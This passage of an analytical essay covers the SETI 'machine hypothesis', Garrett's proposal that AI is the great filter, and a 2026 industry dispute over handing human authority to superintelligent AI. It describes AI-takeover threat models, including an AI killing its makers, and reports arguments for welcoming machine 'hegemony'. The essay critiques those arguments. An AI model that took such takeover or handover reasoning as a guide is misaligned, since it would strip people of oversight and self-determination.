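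Both articles repeat the argument of Rees's 2015 essay that machines will outgrow the limits of organic brains, that life on other planets is very unlikely to be at the same stage as life on ours, and that any intelligence we detect will therefore probably be a machine. In 2021 Rees and Livio also put this in terms of L, the lifetime of a civilization in the Drake equation. An organic civilization may last millennia at most, but its "electronic diaspora" could last for billions of years. They compare the two lifetimes as Dick did, but don't calculate a ratio.

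In 2021 they also described how the change might begin. They expected privately funded thrill seekers to have bases on Mars by 2100. These pioneers would be badly adapted to the planet and would have a strong reason to redesign themselves with genetic and cyborg technology, which might be the first step toward a new species and eventually toward fully inorganic minds. This scenario gives the machine hypothesis a motive for changing one's own body that doesn't depend on competition with rivals, which Dick's Intelligence Principle lacked. Rees and Livio left the scenario out in 2023, and it fits poorly with their later picture of a quiet life, which the descendants of thrill seekers seem unlikely to choose.

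Both articles end by concluding that whatever SETI might find will not be organic, that it will not stay on the surface of the planet where its ancestors evolved, and that we will not be able to understand its intentions. In 2021 Rees and Livio presented these as features that "may characterize" such beings, and wrote that intelligent life is "likely" not to be organic. In 2023 they dropped both qualifications without giving new evidence to justify the added confidence, and they introduced the list by conceding that conjectures about advanced life are on far shakier ground than conjectures about simple life.

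The conclusion about leaving home is the weakest of the three. Machines that need no air or liquid water could leave their planet, but that doesn't mean they would. In his 2015 Nautilus essay, Rees himself had imagined minds living contemplative lives "deep under some planetary ocean".

### From "no idea" to an answer

The two articles differ mainly in how they interpret the silence. In 2021 Rees and Livio admitted that they had "absolutely no idea" what would motivate fully autonomous machines, and they described two extremes. Contemplative machines might move far from any star, because thinking is easier at low temperatures, or hibernate for billions of years until the radiation left over from the Big Bang has cooled well below its present 3 kelvin. (In 2017 Livio and Silk had thought that any surviving species would have to stay near a star for its energy.) Expansionist machines might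 spread through the galaxy by reproducing themselves, which would make them conspicuous. Rees and Livio estimated that, even with known propellants, this would take less time than the roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared. They did not say which extreme they thought more likely.

In 2023 they asked whether machines that live for billions of years make the Fermi paradox much worse, since more of them should exist at any given time, and answered "not really". They argued that we expect other civilizations to be aggressive and expansionist because natural selection has rewarded those traits on Earth. Evolution after humans "will not involve natural selection", they wrote, so the machines need not have those traits and may be leading quiet, contemplative lives.

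This idea was not very new, although Rees and Livio offered it as "a new way of thinking about the Fermi paradox". Dick had suggested in 2003 that machines would rather talk among themselves than signal to us, Ćirković and Bradbury had placed their machines at the cold edge of the galaxy, where they would be hard to detect, and Livio himself had already suggested the idea with Silk. Ćirković's 2008 paper *Against the Empire* had also used similar reasoning about natural selection. Versions of the idea keep appearing. Tomaswick (2026), in *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox*, reports on a paper suggesting that aliens may have left space exploration to superintelligent machines.

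### How much of it is Rees's?

Much of the wording about machines comes from Rees's 2015 essay. Both joint articles reuse its phrases "chemical and metabolic limits", "cerebrations" and "brief sliver of time", and its example of a radio engineer who knows only AM. The 2015 essay says future minds will surpass us as far as we surpass a bug, while the comparison is with slime mold in the 2021 article and a comb jelly in the 2023 article. Rees's essay also describes contemplative machines that do "nothing to reveal their presence", but it does not yet connect them with the end of natural selection.

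Other passages come from Livio's 2017 article with Silk. The 2021 discussion of waste heat follows that article almost sentence by sentence, with "virtually impossible to conceal" softened to "hard to conceal". The 2023 article opens with the same account of Fermi's lunch, including the New Yorker cartoon about aliens stealing trash cans.

The argument for machines in the joint articles seems to have come mainly from Rees, and part of the astronomy from Livio and Silk. But the articles do not show who wrote what. Either author could have reused the other's sentences, and Livio put his name to every joint article.

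### Livio on his own

When Livio speaks alone, he talks mostly about the origin of life. In their 2024 book *Is Earth Exceptional?*, he and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak ask whether life is extremely rare, and intelligent life rarer still. In an interview about the book, Science Friday's *How The Origin Of Life On Earth Can Help Find Life* (2024), Livio explained why chemists have become more hopeful of understanding how life began. Modern cells need proteins to make DNA and DNA to make proteins, so it was hard to see how either came first. RNA can both store information and act as an enzyme, so early life may have relied on RNA alone. Researchers have found ways to make two of RNA's four bases under conditions that plausibly existed on the early Earth, and the same chemistry yields 12 of the 20 amino acids that life uses.

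This progress made Livio more cautious about life elsewhere. Many steps had to happen in the right order in the same place, and nobody can calculate how likely that was. The Milky Way may have a billion Earth-like planets in habitable zones, but Livio could not say that the chance of life on each is better than one in a billion. If it is about that low, Earth may be the only inhabited planet in the galaxy, and we would not need quiet machines to explain the silence. Livio also pushed back his forecast for discovering alien life. In 2015 he said we might find it within ten years if it is common and we are lucky, and in 2024 he put the discovery one or two decades away.

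Livio's confidence still depends on what astronomers find. In May 2025, in the episode "Mario Livio" of the actor Alan Alda's podcast *Clear+Vivid*, he discussed a chemical on a distant planet that might be a sign of life. He was intrigued but not convinced. He said that if the sign were real, it would mean "that our Galaxy is teeming with life".

On Science Friday the host also asked about people who fear that aliens will find us. Livio was not afraid. He argued that any other civilization is probably far older than ours, perhaps by a billion years, so it has probably found us already and is not interested. "We are like worms to them", he said. He did not mention machines. The comparison may explain why nobody contacts us, but it doesn't explain why we see nobody, since a lack of interest in us would not make a civilization hide.

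### Would the machines be quiet?

The 2023 argument depends on the claim that machines escape natural selection. But selection can happen without cells or genes, as long as things copy themselves, the copies differ and pass on their differences, and those differences affect how many further copies they make. The self-reproducing machines of the 2021 article would meet the first condition, and over long enough distances they would probably meet the others.

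A very capable machine might try to prevent this by keeping all its copies identical. Software can check itself for errors, so accidental changes might be extremely rare. But even light crosses the galaxy too slowly for distant copies to stay coordinated, and each would have to adapt to local materials and energy. Over millions of years the copies would grow apart, and those inclined to spread would outnumber those that stayed put. Simple self-copying machines would also evolve, without the intelligence to choose restraint.

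Rees and Livio's argument is partly circular. They infer from the absence of selection that machines need not expand, but a machine can be sure of avoiding selection only if it never spreads. Their scenario is still possible, since a single mind that stays in one place and never reproduces has no competitors and faces no selection. But something else would then have to explain why it is quiet, and they don't say what.

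A related objection is that machines aggressive enough to wipe out their makers would hardly lose all ambition immediately afterwards. This is a problem for people who blame hostile AI for the silence, but less so for Rees and Livio, who wrote only that machines would overtake or transcend their makers. Anyone who finds quiet machines implausible could instead explain the silence by supposing that the arrival of advanced AI destroys both the machines and their makers, or that we are among the first to get this far. The second explanation fits Livio's doubts about how common life is.

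Even if most machines are quiet, one expanding exception in our galaxy could be enough to break the silence. Suppose that N civilizations have produced machines, and that each independently has a chance q of producing ones that expand visibly. The chance that none has done so is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-q)^N$$

If ten civilizations each have a 1% chance of expanding, the probability of silence is about 90%. With 1,000 civilizations it falls to about 0.004%, and each one's chance of expanding would have to be below 0.07% for silence to be as likely as not. Saying that machines "need not" expand is therefore enough if there have been only a few of them, but then their rarity is most of the explanation. If there have been many, there must be some reason why practically all of them stay quiet.

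Ćirković offers such a reason in *Against the Empire*. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps colonizing, with a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to make the best use of its resources. The biological drives he expects to fade include the urges to fill every niche and leave many descendants, which he sees as results of natural selection, not properties of intelligence. Communication delays also make a large civilization less efficient, and a small one need not leave home for fuel. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, while the gravity of the dead star left behind holds at least ten times as much. A city-state could still watch the galaxy through tiny probes, much as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad.

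This is a better argument than the one from 2023, because it gives the machines a reason to stay small. It also partly answers the point about selection. A mind that wants to remain one mind has a good reason not to make distant copies, since the delays would make them drift apart. But some machines might not care about that, and more matter and energy would be useful for almost any goal, including contemplation. Ćirković mentions that efficient city-states might act to contain a neighbor that tried to build an empire. They would then have to act across interstellar distances, and at least some of them would be less quiet.

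Ćirković also thinks that city-states would be nearly invisible, because an efficient system wastes little energy. Livio's own work with Silk counts against this. Ćirković's advanced civilizations use all the energy of their home system. Efficiency lets them do more with that energy, but almost all of it must still leave as heat, so the system would glow in the infrared about as brightly as its star had shone. To stay hidden, the machines would also have to use far less power than they could. The survey of 100,000 galaxies suggests that machines consuming the starlight of a whole galaxy are rare, but it could not detect machines that used much less.

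Rees and Livio face a further difficulty that Ćirković does not. Their third conclusion is that we cannot fathom the machines' motives. If so, we cannot predict whether the machines will be quiet, and silence at most fails to rule them out. Rees and Livio had already written in Nautilus in 2021 that we cannot tell whether the Fermi paradox signifies the machines' "absence or simply their preference".

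## How the five compare, and what follows for AI on Earth

The table compares the five versions. An empty cell means the author did not address the question. Views from the articles that Rees and Livio wrote together are attributed to both.

| | Dick | Shostak | Schneider | Rees | Livio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the change to machines | Any society that can improve its intelligence does so | Engineering is faster than natural selection, and machines design better machines | Artificial minds are faster, more durable and easy to copy | Brains are near their limits, and machines suit space better | As Rees |
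| How long the biological phase lasts | Up to 1,000 years, mostly as a mix of people and machines | A few centuries after radio | A few hundred years | Millennia at most, with perhaps one or two centuries left for us | As Rees |
| What the machines would want | More knowledge and intelligence | Energy and raw materials | Unpredictable, and possibly in conflict with biological life | Unknowable; contemplative or expansionist | Unknowable; perhaps a quiet life |
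| How to search | Look beyond planets, intercept signals between machines, write messages for machines | Spend a few percent of the time on energy-rich places | Listen, but don't send strong signals yet | Start with Earth-like planets, use all wavelengths, look for artifacts | Look for waste heat, giant structures and artifacts |
| Whether they are conscious | | | Perhaps not | Open | Open |
| Whether they endanger us | Capable of "great good or evil" | Hope they are friendly, otherwise negotiate | Possibly more than biological aliens would | AI on Earth might, unless it stays "benevolent" | As Rees for AI on Earth; old alien civilizations probably ignore us |

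Livio's column adds little to Rees's. Even the Mars settlers who redesign themselves in the joint 2021 article appear in an earlier chapter Rees wrote for BBVA OpenMind. Livio's clearest addition is the search for waste heat, which comes from his work with Silk.

The five nearly agree on the length of the biological phase, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks because they all drew on the same short period of human history since the first radios. Their differences hardly matter, since 200 years and 1,000 years are both negligible next to a billion years.

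They differ more on why the change happens. Rees's argument shows that machines could surpass brains, but not that anyone will build them, and Dick tries to fill that gap with his Intelligence Principle. Shostak's argument depends on machines that can improve on their own design. Smithsonian Magazine mentions the objection that machines can become only as smart as their designers. That objection was already doubtful in 2016, when a program beat the world champion at Go after studying huge numbers of games and playing against itself. Rees noted that the program's designers did not know how it made its decisions.

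The machines' goals matter most, because the advice about searching and safety depends on them. Dick expected the machines to want knowledge, so he thought they might study young civilizations, much as anthropologists study human origins, and be "closer than we think". He also wanted SETI researchers to work on messages suited to machines. Schneider gives nearly the opposite advice, to stay quiet, because she thinks nobody can predict such a machine's goals. But staying quiet won't hide much if the machines are already studying us, as Dick thought they might be.

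Dick did not assume that alien machines would be kind. He gave two examples from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, some of which cross the galaxy trying to do good, and Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, machines programmed to seek out and destroy life. He cited David Brin's point that deadly probes like the Berserkers would also explain why we have not heard from extraterrestrials.

Shostak is much less worried. In a Guardian article that Futurism quotes, he wrote that if an alien craft lands on the White House lawn and its occupants turn out to be unfriendly, "there's always negotiation". But negotiation works only if each side has something the other wants or fears. Shostak expects the visitors to be far more capable than we are, so it is hard to see what we could offer.

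### From Earth to space, and back?

All five start from what they expect to happen on Earth and apply it to other planets. Rees was the most explicit, writing in BBVA OpenMind that our firmest guesses about advanced aliens come from Earth's past and from what life on Earth might become. Schneider, in Nautilus, called the human experience "the only example we have". Dick relied on forecasts about machines on Earth by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Shostak reasoned that if we can build machines that beat humans on an IQ test, some extraterrestrials have already done so. In Scientific American, Rees and Livio made their conclusion conditional on alien intelligence having "evolved similarly".

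The machine hypothesis is therefore not independent evidence that machines will replace people on Earth. Someone who reads that most aliens are probably machines and concludes that a takeover here is a law of nature has counted the same forecast twice. Schneider makes this mistake easy when she writes that today's technological developments "may have all happened before, elsewhere in the universe". She may be right, but our main reason for thinking so is that these developments seem to be happening on Earth.

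For now, we can test the hypothesis against events on Earth but can't use it to predict them. If people are still in charge in the year 3000, with very capable machines as their tools, Dick's timetable will have failed in the only case we can check. If machines take over within a century or two, the hypothesis will have its first, and only, confirmed example.

A confirmed detection of machine intelligence would change this, because it would not depend on any forecast about Earth. It would show that such minds are possible. If the source was very old, it would also show that they can last, which is the least supported assumption in Dick's ratio. But it would tell us much less about how many species go this way. Suppose that a share p of civilizations produces lasting machines, and that the machines last r times as long as the biological phase. If both kinds are equally easy to detect, the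 chance that the first one we find is a machine is

$$P(\text{machine}) = \frac{pr}{1+pr}$$

With Dick's figures, r is a million. The chance is then 99.9999% if every civilization produces lasting machines, and still 99.9% if only one in 1,000 does. Learning that the source was a machine would therefore hardly help us tell these cases apart, or judge whether Earth is likely to produce lasting machines.

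A signal might not reveal what had become of the builders either. Rees allowed that they might still live on their home planet or have died out long ago. Their fate is the most important question for people wondering about AI on Earth, but even finding the home planet might not answer it. According to *Electronic E.T*, Shostak pointed out that simple life could remain on a world after its most intelligent inhabitants had gone digital and left.

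### Should we welcome conscious machines?

Rees and Livio said little about AI on Earth. They wrote in Nautilus in 2021 that they did not expect, and certainly did not wish for, very rapid changes in humanity on Earth, but that our survival may depend on keeping AI "benevolent". They did not explain what benevolence would require or how to ensure it, and they left the remark out of the 2023 article.

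In both articles they also asked whether the machines would be conscious. They wrote that the posthuman future seems bleak if the machines are "zombies" with no inner life, but that we should welcome their future "hegemony" if the machines are conscious. In 2023 they strengthened "should" to "should surely".

This last step doesn't follow. A conscious machine could have aims that are terrible for everyone else, as conscious human tyrants have had. It could also be miserable, and a galaxy full of miserable machines might be worse than an empty one. Even machines that were happy and treated each other well might treat people badly, as people have treated many animals.

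Schneider suggests that a conscious machine might value us because it recognized that we have experiences too. That could supply part of what is missing, but recognition may not be enough, since most people believe that pigs have experiences and many eat them anyway.

Perhaps Rees and Livio meant only that if machines are going to inherit the galaxy anyway, conscious ones would be better than unconscious ones. This weaker claim is more plausible, provided that the machines' lives are worth living, but it is only a reason to prefer one kind of successor to another. Rees and Livio also concluded that we cannot fathom the motives of such machines, and without some idea of what they want, we can't know whether to welcome their rule.

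A related dispute broke out among AI companies in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters base their argument on AI's competence, not on whether it is conscious. They say that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

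Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he favors surrendering human free will. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

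Amodei also said that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. This is another objection to Rees and Livio, because machines could be conscious, competent and kind and still rule people who had never agreed to it. The machine hypothesis doesn't distinguish between takeovers with and without consent. Dick cited both Moravec, who described machines displacing us, and Kurzweil, who expects people to choose to have their brains scanned and live on as software, but the two outcomes are the same to an astronomer counting civilizations.

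### AI as the great filter

All five expect the machines to survive, but Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, thinks they usually don't. A *great filter* is a step that almost no life gets past on the way to a civilization spread among the stars. It may be behind us, for example in the origin of life, or still ahead. Rees and Livio offered their quiet machines in 2023 as an alternative to this idea. Garrett proposed that AI is the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024).

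Garrett described two ways AI could wipe out a species that still lives on one planet. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may use it as a weapon, and it may make decisions so fast that a conflict escalates far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent AI would no longer need its makers and might see them as a waste of energy and space. It could then kill them, for example with an engineered virus. Garrett expects that a species will usually still be on one planet when it faces these dangers, because AI depends mostly on computing and data, while space travel is limited by energy and materials.

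On this view L, the lifetime of a technological civilization, is about 100 to 200 years. Garrett put the first three factors of the Drake equation at about 0.1 together and used an optimistic 0.1 for the next three, which gives

$$N \approx 0.01\,L$$

The galaxy would then hold one or two civilizations at a time, including ours, so it is no surprise that we hear nothing.

This shows that short lifetimes are compatible with the silence, but not that they cause it. Garrett himself noted that biologists suggest far smaller values for the chances of life, intelligence and technology. If those three factors multiply to one in a billion, the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.0001 civilizations even if each lasted a million years, so we would hear nothing no matter how safe AI was.

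Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) also objects that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to biological civilizations, but the machines that replace them should go on to explore space, and we should see signs of that. Garrett anticipated this. He agreed that machines would be especially well suited to space travel, and took their absence as a sign that something stops them too. A nuclear war might stop them if it destroyed the computers along with the people. But a virus that killed the people would leave the machines unharmed, and Garrett did not explain what would destroy them afterwards. An AI that outlives its makers is therefore a poor candidate for the great filter, even though it is a serious danger to them.

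Garrett advised governments to agree quickly on strict global rules for AI, although he thought regulation would be very difficult, "if not impossible". He also recommended settling several planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone and isolated outposts could serve as test sites for advanced AI. A reader of Centauri Dreams replied that superintelligent AIs would reach a space colony before the people did. Distance would protect settlers from a nuclear war on Earth, but it would protect them much less from an intelligent opponent that travels better than they do.

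The silence is also poor evidence about the danger of AI in general. Consider what might happen after a species builds a superintelligent AI:

| Outcome | Do the makers survive? | Would we see anything? |
|---|---|---|
| The makers keep control and spread through the galaxy | Yes | Probably |
| The makers keep control and stay at home | Yes | Probably not |
| The AI destroys its makers and spreads | No | Probably |
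| The AI destroys its makers and stays quiet | No | Probably not |
| The AI and its makers both perish | No | Probably not |

The silence is evidence against the two outcomes in which someone spreads, but the makers survive in one of these and die in the other. The makers also survive in some of the outcomes that leave the sky quiet and die in others. If nobody else in the galaxy has ever built an AI, we can't learn anything from the silence about any of these outcomes.

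People who worry about AI on Earth have reasons that don't depend on astronomical evidence. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and says there is not yet a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

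### One or two more centuries?

Rees and Livio wrote in 2023 that it may be only "one or two more centuries" before machines overtake us. In February 2021 they had written "a few more centuries", but Rees, writing alone, had used the shorter figure in 2015 and used it again in The Conversation in 2021. The change therefore seems to reflect loose wording, not new evidence.

Other forecasts are shorter-term. In the Guardian article that Futurism quotes, Shostak wrote that AI researchers expect machines to be able to beat humans on an IQ test by mid-century.

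That milestone is narrower than what Rees and Livio meant by machines that overtake or transcend humans. A machine could beat everyone on such a test while people still owned it, directed it and did the physical work. But the rest might follow quickly. In BBVA OpenMind, Rees recalled the mathematician I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that machines that surpass us could design even more intelligent machines, along with robots to build things for them.

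Some people in the industry expect a much shorter wait. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. In November, Mills reported that breakthroughs in math and reasoning had convinced insiders that superintelligence is imminent.

The difference is trivial for the machine hypothesis, but it matters for what Rees and Livio said about people. In 2021 they thought the change might happen fastest away from Earth, and they expected thrill seekers to have bases on Mars by 2100. If the mid-century estimate is roughly right, machines on Earth will beat humans on IQ tests about 50 years before 2100. That would support Garrett's claim that AI comes before the settlement of other planets, and it would mean that people have to keep AI "benevolent" while nearly everyone still lives on Earth.
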